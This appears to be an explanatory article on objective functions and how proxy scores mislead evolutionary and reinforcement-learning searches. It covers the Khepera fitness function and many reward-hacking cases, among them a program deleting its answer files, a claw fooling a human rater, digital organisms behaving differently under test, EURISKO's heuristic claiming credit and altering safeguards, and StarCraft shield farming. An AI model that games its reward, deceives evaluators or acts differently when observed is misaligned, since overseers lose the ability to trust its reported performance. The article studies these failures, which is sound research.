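# Writing objective functions for evolved and learned agents, and how proxy objectives mislead search

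## What an objective function does and why designers use stand-ins

An objective function is a rule that gives each candidate behaviour a number. A search procedure then looks for behaviour that raises the number, or lowers it if it measures errors or expense. Engineers use such searches to produce robot controllers, game players and other programs that nobody knows how to write line by line. Objective functions are called fitness functions in evolutionary computing, reward functions in reinforcement learning and cost functions in control engineering. The designer writes the rule and a computer does the searching, so the result is limited by how well the number matches what the designer wanted. That match is often poor, partly because of how the searches work.

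### Two kinds of search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and breeds varied copies of the best. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran one on a physical robot called Khepera, a disc 55 mm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that respond to nearby objects. Each candidate was a list of connection strengths for a small neural network that turned sensor readings into wheel speeds. The computer loaded one network, let the robot drive for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds each, and recorded its score. It then spun the wheels at random for five seconds so that the next candidate would not benefit from where the last one stopped. After testing 80 candidates, it picked parents at random, favoring higher scorers, then recombined some of them, added small random changes and started again. A generation took about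 39 minutes, and a run lasted 100 generations.

A reinforcement learner usually improves one agent while that agent acts. At each step the environment is in some state (for a robot, its position and sensor readings), the agent takes an action, and a new state and a reward follow. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Learning changes the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, in which a discount factor γ usually shrinks the later ones:

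return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 0.35 to the return if it arrives ten steps from now and 0.12 if it arrives after twenty, so a faster route to the same reward gives a higher return. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes agents as more far-sighted the closer γ is to 1.

An evolutionary algorithm needs only one score for a candidate's whole life, while a reinforcement learner can use a reward at every step, but both optimise a number. The robot's body, its surroundings and the starting point affect which behaviours a search can reach, and the score determines which of those it favours. If two behaviours score the same, the search has no basis for preferring one, even if they look very different to the designer.

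### The goal, the proxy and what the search finds

The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, whether or not anyone can write it as a formula. The proxy objective is the measurable stand-in that the search optimises. The behaviour the search finds may not resemble either.

Wales, Wells and Meeden, in *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*, evolved controllers for a simulated Khepera with the goal of travelling the full length of a labyrinth, a single winding passage without branches. One of their proxies was the share of the floor that the robot covered, measured by laying a grid over the labyrinth and counting the squares the robot visited. This is almost the same as the goal, since a robot that finishes the labyrinth must cover a lot of floor. But the grid squares were 30 units wide and the robot was 60 units across, so a robot that weaves from side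 to side collects more squares per stretch of corridor than one that drives straight. The evolved robots often wove. Others clung to the walls and moved too slowly to finish. Robots that evolved under this score did consistently well only in the simplest labyrinth, which had only right-angled corners. The success rates are rough because each pairing of score and labyrinth had four evolutionary runs, but the reason for the weaving is clear from the geometry.

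Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when a search scores well on the proxy through behaviour that fails the intended goal. The weaving is a mild case, since the robots still made progress along the corridor. An environment exploit is reward hacking through a bug or omission in the simulator or surroundings, and the scoring formula may be fine.

People often sum this up with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. For example, floor coverage may well have been a decent sign of good driving among robots that nobody had selected for coverage. The law is a useful saying, but it doesn't help designers predict which measures will fail, how soon or how badly.

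### Why not score the goal itself?

The obvious solution is to drop the stand-in and reward the goal itself. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, as summarized in *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, recommends this for chess, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, and nothing for capturing pieces. A program rewarded for captures may take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

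Rewarding an agent only when it reaches the goal works if it sometimes succeeds. Under this sparse reward, all failed attempts earn the same total, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. The learner therefore has no signal to learn from before its first success, and afterwards it still has to work out which of its many steps mattered. Evolutionary roboticists call the lack of an initial signal the bootstrap problem. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) gives the example of a robot that must find scattered objects and carry them to a nest. The most direct score counts the objects in the nest at the end. The random controllers in the first generation can neither steer nor recognise an object, so they will almost certainly all score zero, and selection will have no basis for choosing among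 them.

So designers add reward along the way, for instance for getting closer to the goal. This is a dense reward, and it brings back the stand-in. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, describes what goes wrong with the most common choice, straight-line distance: there is rarely a straight path to the target, so the distance can shrink while the agent makes no real progress. In a maze, the spot nearest the exit as the crow flies may be a dead end. (Reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards, has a form that provably avoids changing which policies are best.)

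How sparse a reward can be before learning fails depends on the task, and designers may give up on sparse rewards too early. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to bring a crystal to a target orientation, with a reward of 100 on arrival. One version added rewards that depended on the direction and size of each move, while the other only subtracted 1 per step. Over five training runs of each, the sparse version learned more slowly but performed equally well by the end. Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, got a similar result with a task that looks harder. Their robot earned points only for time spent under a lit lamp, and turning on the lamp, which earned no points, required crossing a patch of floor at the far end of the arena. Evolution still found controllers that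 scored 0.5 to 0.6. The maximum was 1, but no robot could reach it because the trip takes time. The small arena probably helped, since some of the successful robots drove in loops that took them over both places.

Designers also use stand-ins because measuring the real quantity can take extra equipment or too much time. A simulator can report the exact distance between a robot and a wall, but Floreano and Urzelai note that measuring it on a real robot takes an outside positioning system or a camera with tracking software. Time can be a bigger obstacle. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada wanted a robot that returned to a charger when its battery ran low. The real battery lasted about 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, so the experiment would have taken about six years. They gave the robot a simulated battery that lasted 20 seconds, and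 finished in ten days. This stand-in replaced part of the robot's world and left the score unchanged.

Designers also face goals that nobody can state. Floreano and Urzelai say that no one can infer a fitness function from a description of the expected result; people write one from experience, watch what it produces and revise it. Their example is a legged robot that should walk. If the score is distance covered, the robot may crawl. Scoring the right leg rhythm requires the designer to know that rhythm beforehand. If the score rewards current to the motors and a belly clear of the floor, the robot may dance on the spot. Very few people could write down the test that lets most of us recognize walking at a glance.

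### The Khepera function, term by term

Floreano and Mondada wanted a robot that would explore as much as possible of a looping corridor, 8 to 12 cm wide, without hitting anything. Exploration is hard to measure from inside the robot, so they built a score out of quantities that the robot could read from its own wheels and sensors at every step:

score = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

V is the average speed of the two wheels, regardless of direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Δv is the absolute difference between the signed wheel speeds (forward positive, backward negative), scaled to be 0 when the wheels turn at the same speed in the same direction and 1 when they turn at full speed in opposite directions. The last quantity, i, is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, near 0 in open space and near 1 against a wall. The illustrative numbers below show what each term contributes.

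| Behaviour | V | Δv | i | V alone | V × (1 − √Δv) | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spins on the spot at full speed, away from walls | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives straight into a wall, wheels still turning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Creeps straight ahead at 2 mm/s, away from walls | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Cruises down the corridor with small corrections | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
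| Drives straight at full speed across open floor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If V is the only term, the spinning robot scores as high as the perfect driver and higher than the careful one in the corridor. Spinning is also the easiest way to score well, since it takes no sensing and never brings the robot up against anything. The straightness term reduces the spinning robot's score to zero, but a robot that has driven into a wall still gets full marks as long as its wheels keep slipping. If the motors stall, V falls and the score falls with it. Only the proximity term directly penalizes being near the wall.

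Those outcomes are deduced from the formula, since the 1994 experiments always used all three terms. Floreano and Mondada did drop the straightness term for the battery experiment, and remarked that a robot could then do reasonably well by spinning far from the walls. The evolved robots instead crossed the arena in long, nearly straight runs, probably because the battery and charging patch made spinning a poor strategy. A full battery lasted 50 steps, recharging extended the robot's life to at most 150, and the total score was always divided by 150. A robot that spun perfectly but never recharged would therefore score at most 50/150, or 0.33, while the estimated maximum for a robot that kept recharging was 0.7. Spinning on the charging patch would not have helped either, because time there earned nothing.

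The form of the formula matters as much as the choice of terms. Because the terms are multiplied, a zero in any one makes the whole score zero. If the designers had added them instead, a robot standing still in open space would score 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 out of 3, the same as the cruising robot in the table (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.6). The square root increases the penalty for slight turns. A Δv of 0.04 lowers the score by 20 per cent, but would lower it by only 4 per cent without the square root.

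In the actual runs, most of the first robots rotated in place, and the best crept straight ahead at about 2 mm/s. Selection could still favor creeping, because it scores 0.025 in the table and rotating in place scores 0. By around generation 50, the best robots drove smooth laps without touching the walls. Their speed levelled off at 48 mm/s out of a possible 80, which Floreano and Mondada attribute to the sensors updating only every 300 milliseconds. At top speed, a robot would travel 24 mm between readings, in a corridor that left it only 25 to 65 mm to spare. *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots* explains that a score of 1 requires full speed in a straight line through open space, so the best scores of around 0.3 were not a failure. The designers had also left the direction of travel open, and in every run the robots ended up driving with the six-sensor side in front,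 because those that led with the two-sensor side got stuck in corners and died out.

This proxy objective works about as well as one can, yet nothing in its formula measures exploration, which was the goal. In a large empty room, the same robot could run one wheel at full speed and the other 8 per cent slower, and it would score 0.77 for driving in the same circle for ever. The function worked because the robot was in a narrow loop, where the only way to keep moving fast, straight and clear of the walls is to go round, so the corridor made up for the missing exploration term.

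### Kinds of evidence

Evidence that proxies mislead comes in several forms, which support different conclusions. A case report shows that something can happen, and the review *Evolutionary robotics* argues that a result seen once supports no other conclusion. Counting the reports doesn't show how often failures occur because, as Nelson and colleagues observe, most attempts that produced no working controller were probably never published, while a robot that cheats in an amusing way makes a good story. Observing a system in use can give a rate, but only for that system and only for the hacks that somebody noticed. A theorem holds for every case that meets its assumptions, but a given robot or program may not meet them. Controlled experiments, in which the same learner trains under different objectives, come closest to showing that the objective caused the failure, but usually in worlds much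 simpler than the ones people care about. Surveys and trials of designers help show how good people are at writing objective functions, which the other kinds of evidence don't address.

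## Case reports of searches that met the objective and missed the goal

Researchers who evolve or train agents have long shared stories about searches that scored well but did the wrong thing. Most of the famous ones appear in two published collections. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), the organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received about 90 stories and printed 27. Lehman, Clune and colleagues published the journal version in 2020 with 32 stories. They made the people behind each chosen story co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand.

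In the sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) extend the search for stories to machine learning in general. They posted a call on social media and wrote to people who had already told them a good story, sometimes at a conference. The paper presents 26 anecdotes, 16 newly documented and 10 from papers, interviews and blog posts. They mostly kept to surprises that researchers came across while working on something else, and left out most staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone.

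Both collections include successes, so neither total is a count of reward hacks. The successes include a move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled professional players and helped win the game, and an evolved table design that somebody built and used for nearly two decades. Dharna and colleagues file 12 of their 26 stories under reward hacking, and separate the environment exploits from the cases where the scoring rule was at fault. They admit that this distinction is fuzzy, and some cases fit both categories.

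### Flaws in the score

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies of simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. To get creatures that moved well on land, Sims scored each one by its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid. They started upright and covered ground by toppling over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. A rigid pole that topples about its foot moves its midpoint sideways by half its height, so a 10-metre pole would average 0.5 metres per second without moving a joint, and a pole twice as tall would average twice that. Sims kept the formula but gave each creature time to fall over and settle before measuring its movement.

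Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* records two scoring rules that both went wrong. The first was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached. It mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then switched to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, a rule that gives a motionless tower no score. Scores improved nearly tenfold, and when Krcah looked at the creatures to see why, some had evolved into a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. The pole kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up into the air. The numbers below are illustrative, apart from the size and jump of the small creature.

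| Creature | Greatest height of centre of gravity | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | Greatest gap between the ground and the whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm tall, jumps 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| 100 cm tower, never moves | 50 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 70 cm pole with a heavy head, tips over | about 60 cm | up to 70 cm | close to 0 cm |

More than half of the small jumper's score under the first rule comes from standing still, which is why a creature can win on height alone. The second rule fails because the block that is lowest at the start need not be lowest later, and Krcah's rule still measured the same block after the creature had turned upside down. The last column, which is not one of Krcah's rules, measures what most people mean by a jump. The anecdote ends with the tumbling poles and doesn't describe a third attempt.

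GenProg repairs buggy software by evolving variants of the faulty code and scoring each one by the number of human-written tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Nobody had written a test to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, because a human programmer would not need to be told that it should.

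In another set of repair experiments, the score was the difference between a program's output and the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, though all of them were still broken. One candidate had deleted the stored files when it ran, and with nothing left to compare against, the scoring code gave every candidate a perfect score. A third project limited how much processor time a program could use, and evolution produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none. The researchers rewrote the scores or banned particular behaviours, and eventually got working repairs. The deleted files could as easily count as an environment exploit, because the scoring rule was sensible and the mistake was to leave the answers where a candidate could erase them.

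Experts leave out constraints that seem too obvious to mention. An evolved lens system beat the best known designs by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. William Punch worked with physicists to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring candidates with the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists patched the model, evolution found an arrangement that broke a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

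The same kind of omission can threaten equipment. Dharna and colleagues retell an interview with Martin Riedmiller, whose team trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The network kept the plasma stable, which the physicists had doubted it could do, but it did so partly by using coils meant for another purpose in a way that put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to do it again. The team removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it, and the new controller worked without the strain.

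### Points that never run out

Sims's towers could each fall only once. Some of the worst mismatches occur when an agent can collect the same reward again and again.

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI researchers trained a reinforcement learner on the game's own score, assuming that the score would reflect how well the boat raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it turned in a wide circle, knocking over three targets and timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, it scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players. According to the researchers, no boat that completed the course normally could score as much. Dharna and colleagues don't describe a repair, but they suggest that the agent would probably not have circled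 forever on a course with no lagoon or with its targets in different places, in which case the same scoring rule might have seemed sound.

In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A win is easy to detect but so rare that rewarding it alone teaches an agent nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on a deliberate stand-in, the game score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. The score got agents past the bootstrap problem, but in a 2021 competition many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of going down.

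An agent can also collect a reward for exploring without exploring. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokemon Red, a long role-playing game in which useful rewards can be tens of thousands of actions apart. To encourage exploration, Whidden's program compared a shrunken copy of the current screen with its stored copies at every step. If none was close enough, it rewarded the agent and stored the new copy. The agent quickly left the starting room, but then stopped in a part of the first town where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked about. Their movements combined to produce many new screens, so the agent could keep earning rewards without moving on. Two characters who can each stand on any of ten squares already give about 100 different pictures. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

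That fix was easy because the cause was visible on the screen. In principle, though, a high enough threshold would also stop rewarding places that are new but look similar to old ones. Dharna and colleagues consider a different remedy, describing the scene to the agent in words or categories ("there are flowers") instead of pixels. They doubt that this would solve the problem, because the agent might then find an endless source of novelty in the descriptions.

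Human judgment can also be a misleading proxy. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot claw to grasp an object using a person's feedback. The person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to success, and the learner inferred a reward function from those choices. Because the person saw the scene from a single camera, the robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team solved the problem for this task by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The cues made the person's judgments more accurate, but the agent was still trained on how the grasp looked to that person.

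### Flaws in the world

The cases that follow are mostly environment exploits.

Sims also had trouble with creatures evolved to swim. The simulator moved them forward in small time steps and treated velocities as constant during each step, which is called the Euler method. This works well for slow movement, but the errors add energy when something moves back and forth quickly. For a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², where h is the length of the step in seconds and ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second. With steps of a hundredth of a second, an oscillation at ω = 1 gains about 1 per cent per second, which is too little to notice. At ω = 50, or about eight times a second, it gains 25 per cent with every step, so its energy grows about ninefold in a tenth of a second. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, but some evolved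 to twitch small body parts very fast, and the accumulated errors pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Others, bred to jump, knocked two of their own corners together in a way that made the collision code throw them into the air. Sims fixed the bugs, and the creatures then evolved more plausible ways of moving.

Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into a related problem about two decades later with soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and the steps were then so long that the lower cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells out forcefully, and the robots vibrated across the floor on the energy this added. To get realistic results, the team had to increase damping at the ground,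 set a minimum body size, and change the rule for choosing the time step.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable wound on two drums, and the software controls the braking pressure on the drums. A good score required a quick stop with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found nothing wrong with the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The evolved programs applied forces that would have destroyed a real aircraft. The resulting number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a landing with no force and gave it a perfect score.

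A learned simulator can be wrong in even more places. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks to imitate a scene from the shooting game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. One network compressed each picture into a short list of numbers, and another predicted the next list from the current one and the player's action. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small controller entirely inside this imitation. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imitation monsters from firing at all during some runs. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. The real game doesn't allow this. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a controller like this tends to visit situations far from the networks' training data, where their predictions are wrong. They also point out that the controller could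 read the prediction network's internal memory, which is a bit like letting a player see inside the game engine.

Evolution on real hardware can't exploit simulator bugs, but it can exploit the hardware's surroundings. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) evolved electronic circuits on a board of programmable switches to produce an oscillator, a circuit that emits a steady wave. They left out capacitors, which normally set the rhythm, to see what evolution would use instead. Their score rewarded any measurable signal, closeness to 25,000 cycles per second, and steadiness. They rewarded any signal so that early circuits would have something to build on, even if they only produced noise.

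One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but when Bird and Layzell connected an oscilloscope, they saw a signal whose frequency jumped around. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the copper tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers, so it would presumably have failed in a room without them. The scoring rule sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signal looked steady over so short a time. The rule also gave credit for noise, which rewarded circuits for being good amplifiers.

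One task in the game NetHack is to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Earlier learning methods often failed at it. Martin Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a reward function built from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in the game. The agent passed the success check 40 per cent of the time, but it did so without leaving the first level. It found a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which in NetHack causes hallucinations. While the agent is hallucinating, every monster on the screen changes its appearance at random at each step. A monster next to the agent often ended up looking like the Oracle, and the success check went by appearance.

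### Why searches reach the exploit first

According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a loophole is often functionally simpler than the behaviour the designer intended, which would explain most of these cases. A tower needs only a certain shape to fall over, while a walker must move several joints in the right order. Returning an empty list takes one line of code. Eating a mold on the first level is presumably easier than surviving at least three more levels of monsters.

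Search tends to land on the kind of solution that is easiest to hit, and the best support for this comes from an experiment with small two-wheeled robots. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections between the robots' light sensors and wheels, and the robots earned points for reaching a light. They wanted to see whether evolution would find the well-known design, in which each wheel is driven by the sensor on the opposite side. The evolved robots often spun in lopsided circles that drifted towards the light. Watson and Ficici found that an extremely large share of the possible connection settings produced spinning, while the well-known design needed a delicate balance and took up a tiny share. Spinning also worked better at high speed and was less likely to leave the robot stuck in a corner. In this case the solution that was easiest to hit also did the job, but the search process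 doesn't guarantee that.

A Minecraft experiment suggests that an agent's earlier training can affect whether it learns an exploit. OpenAI researchers trained a network to imitate people playing the game in online videos, then trained it further with rewards for obtaining items. Because of a glitch, a player who clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment could make the item appear without crafting it. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. The agent learned to collect these phantom items and never progressed to making a pickaxe. Another version of the network, which had trained only on the first few minutes of people's games, did not learn the exploit. People spend those minutes making simple tools, and the researchers suspect that this version was already good enough at real crafting to earn more reward that way.

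An exploit may score higher than the intended behaviour, or it may only be easier to reach. In Minecraft, a real crafting table eventually leads to better tools and many more rewards than the phantom one, so a learner with the right skills can get past the exploit. In CoastRunners, circling scored more than finishing the race could. Better training would have produced a boat that circled more efficiently, and only a different score or a different course could have changed the outcome.

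A stronger search can also find exploits nobody has seen before. Dharna and colleagues note that earlier algorithms had trained on the same NetHack task without finding the hallucination trick. Klissarov and colleagues speculate that their method explored more deeply and so found rarer features of the game. If so, a score that has worked well for years may stop working when somebody trains a better agent on it. But the methods also rewarded different things on the way to the Oracle, and nobody varied the strength of the search while holding the rest fixed. The language model's preferences may have steered the agent towards odd game events in particular.

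A team at the University of Freiburg used a simple version of a decades-old evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game Q*bert. It found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the next one. The platforms blinked and the score kept rising to nearly a million, while the previous best for such programs was about 24,000. People had played the game for decades, and even developers of the original game did not know about the bug. The algorithm's sophistication may have mattered less than the very large number of things it tried that no human player would bother with.

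Similar exploits appear under very different algorithms, so it is hard to blame any one algorithm. An evolutionary search for varied ways of walking produced a gait in which a simulated six-legged robot flipped over and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. Years later, after researchers removed the rule that ended an attempt when the body sank too low, a simulated humanoid trained by reinforcement learning dropped to the ground and glided along on its hips. Neither research group had expected movement with almost no foot contact to be possible. Reinforcement learners in a two-dimensional world have also found strategies similar to Sims's falling towers.

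### Finding and fixing the exploits

In most of these cases the score didn't reveal the failure, except that it was often too good. Krcah's jumps improved nearly tenfold, Feldt's aircraft landed perfectly within a few generations, and the GenProg candidates' scores became flawless all at once. When the researchers looked at the behaviour itself, they quickly saw the problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* advises watching simulated solutions regularly and reviewing an experiment as an adversary would, looking for what an agent might exploit. This is good advice, but it is less reliable in cases like the claw, where the agent had trained on what an observer could see.

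One fix is not always enough. Researchers had to patch several rounds of exploits when training agents to play hide-and-seek and to fight battles in the game StarCraft. Charles Ofria had a similar problem with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to study how they adapt to high mutation rates without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. So the system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

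Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. Speeds still rose, though less, because organisms had evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that made them faster. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, about half of its descendants would be fast in the main environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test, tracking how fast organisms copied themselves in the main environment, and removing any that did so faster than their ancestors. The earlier versions had measured only a sample of behaviour under special conditions, and organisms had evolved so that the sample did not represent the rest.

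### What the collections leave out

Both sets of editors chose stories for being surprising. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" collection, and Dharna and colleagues asked especially for behavior that people might see as unsafe. This favors spectacular failures and leaves out exploits that nobody noticed. Such collections are unlikely to include cases like the weaving labyrinth robots of Wales, Wells and Meeden, though small mismatches of that sort may do more damage to ordinary projects because they are harder to spot.

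The collections also can't show how often searches go wrong. The first drew about 90 submissions from people who answered an email, and nobody recorded how many experiments those people had run or how often their first scoring rule had worked. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless describe surprise in digital evolution as common, and Dharna and colleagues describe unexpected behaviour as commonplace in modern AI. They may well be right, and the impressions of people who have spent careers on this work deserve some weight. But the same stories could have come from a field where one experiment in three goes wrong or from one where one in a thousand does. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* suggests surveying practitioners to find out how often surprises happen, but notes that the survey would still depend on self-reports.

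The two collections are also not independent. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped organise both, and the second retells Sims's towers, the upside-down walker and Ofria's organisms from the first, so adding up cases across the two would count some of them twice.

Most of the stories are also recollections. Sims's experiments were more than twenty years old when the first collection appeared. Lehman and colleagues say they wrote the stories down partly because word of mouth is prone to error. First-hand accounts reduce that risk but don't remove it. Some cases, such as the evolved radio and the Doom controller, have a published record from the time.

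Explanations of why these searches went wrong need more caution than reports of what happened. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes an outcome look more predictable than it was. It can also make a cause look more certain. Whidden's account includes something close to a test, because only the threshold was raised and the agent then moved on. The lagoon plausibly caused the circling in CoastRunners, but nobody reports having trained the same agent on a course without one. In at least one case, the researchers could not settle on a cause. Michael Dennis and colleagues trained a program to create difficulties for two robot controllers and rewarded it for widening the gap between their scores. It applied stronger forces to one controller than to the other. The researchers suspect that it could tell the two apart by the positions they tended to get into.

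## Case studies of agents trained to chase, fight or defend

It is easy to tell whether an agent won a fight, caught its target or defended a place, but a reward for the result alone is sparse, and an agent that succeeds may just have been lucky. These goals also come with limits that people often leave unstated. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, note that a fighter pilot may have to save resources, use sensors sparingly to stay undetected, and consider risk and safety. A pilot also knows not to sacrifice a wingman for a quicker win, but a program may learn to do so unless the score penalizes it.

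An agent's success rate also depends on its opponent. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, trained an agent to pursue, lock on to and shoot down another aircraft in simulation, with success rates of up to 100 per cent. But the other aircraft only flew straight, weaved or circled, so the figure is a poor guide to how the agent would do against an opponent that was trying to win.

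### EURISKO's fleets

In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, used a program called EURISKO to design fleets for a tournament version of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spends a fixed budget on spaceships, and the fleets then fight under a long rulebook. EURISKO stored its knowledge as concepts, each with a Worth score of up to 1000. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes how the program simulated battles between fleet designs and adjusted the scores, lowering the Energy Gun's, for example, from 500 to 100. As each new fleet beat the last, the program derived the general rules that more ships, more armor and smaller ships were better.

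Lenat won the national championship in 1981. An article from 1984 describes his fleet as 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, but in 2009 Lenat remembered a huge number of small ships with powerful weapons and no defences. In both versions, a mass of cheap ships that barely moved beat more sophisticated fleets. The organisers changed the rules, but Lenat won again in 1982 with much the same strategy, because EURISKO had found that the rules let a fleet destroy its own ships. The organisers then said they would end the tournament if EURISKO won a third time, and Lenat stopped entering.

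This may not count as reward hacking, because EURISKO's score was victory under the rules, and Lenat wanted victory. The organisers, however, presumably wanted the rules to produce something like a believable space battle, so for them the rules were a proxy that had failed. It is also unclear how much of the result came from the search. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Lenat took 60 per cent of the credit and gave EURISKO 40. According to the post, even this may have been generous to the program, since Lenat was trying to promote it.

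EURISKO's other famous exploit was clearly a hack. The program could write new heuristics (rules of thumb for finding good ideas), and each concept had a slot that listed its creators. A heuristic gained Worth when it helped to discover something valuable. One of the first that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's team could not see why, so they watched it run. Whenever a promising new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of creators. This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics could change any part of the program, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the heuristics could not modify it.

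### Shield farming, running away and surfing on boxes

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles from the game StarCraft II in which a separate learner controls each unit on one side. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, who released it in 2019, rewarded the learners for damaging enemy units' hit points or shields. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. According to Samvelyan, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, the learners stopped finishing off Protoss units when they had the chance, let the shields recover, and damaged them again.

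Suppose a unit has 80 shield points and 80 hit points. Killing it straight away earns 160 points. Stripping its shield four times, letting it grow back each time, and then killing it earns 4 × 80 + 160 = 480. A bonus for winning doesn't prevent this, because the agents can farm the shields first and win afterwards. Only a time limit or heavy discounting gives them a reason to hurry. Subtracting a point for each shield point that grows back would cancel the gain from each cycle.

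In another exploit, the same project's agents hardly fought. Their rewards rose during training, and the researchers thought they were learning to win. The researchers then looked at the battles and saw that the agents were leaving the area in which the simulator let them control their units. Control then returned to StarCraft II's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent and fought the battle for them. Samvelyan's team changed how the simulator handled the boundary so that the built-in player could not take over.

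Dharna and colleagues say this happened after the team had patched the shield exploit. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, says it happened during the first experiments, before the team had added any reward shaping. If Foerster is right, the agents were presumably rewarded only for winning. In that case the score matched the goal, and the problem came from a flaw in the simulator rather than from an intermediate reward.

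Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI also used a reward close to the goal when they trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders scored while they were all out of sight, and the seekers scored when they could see a hider. At first the playground had no edges. The hiders, who had a head start, always won by picking up a wall and running backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers put walls around the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

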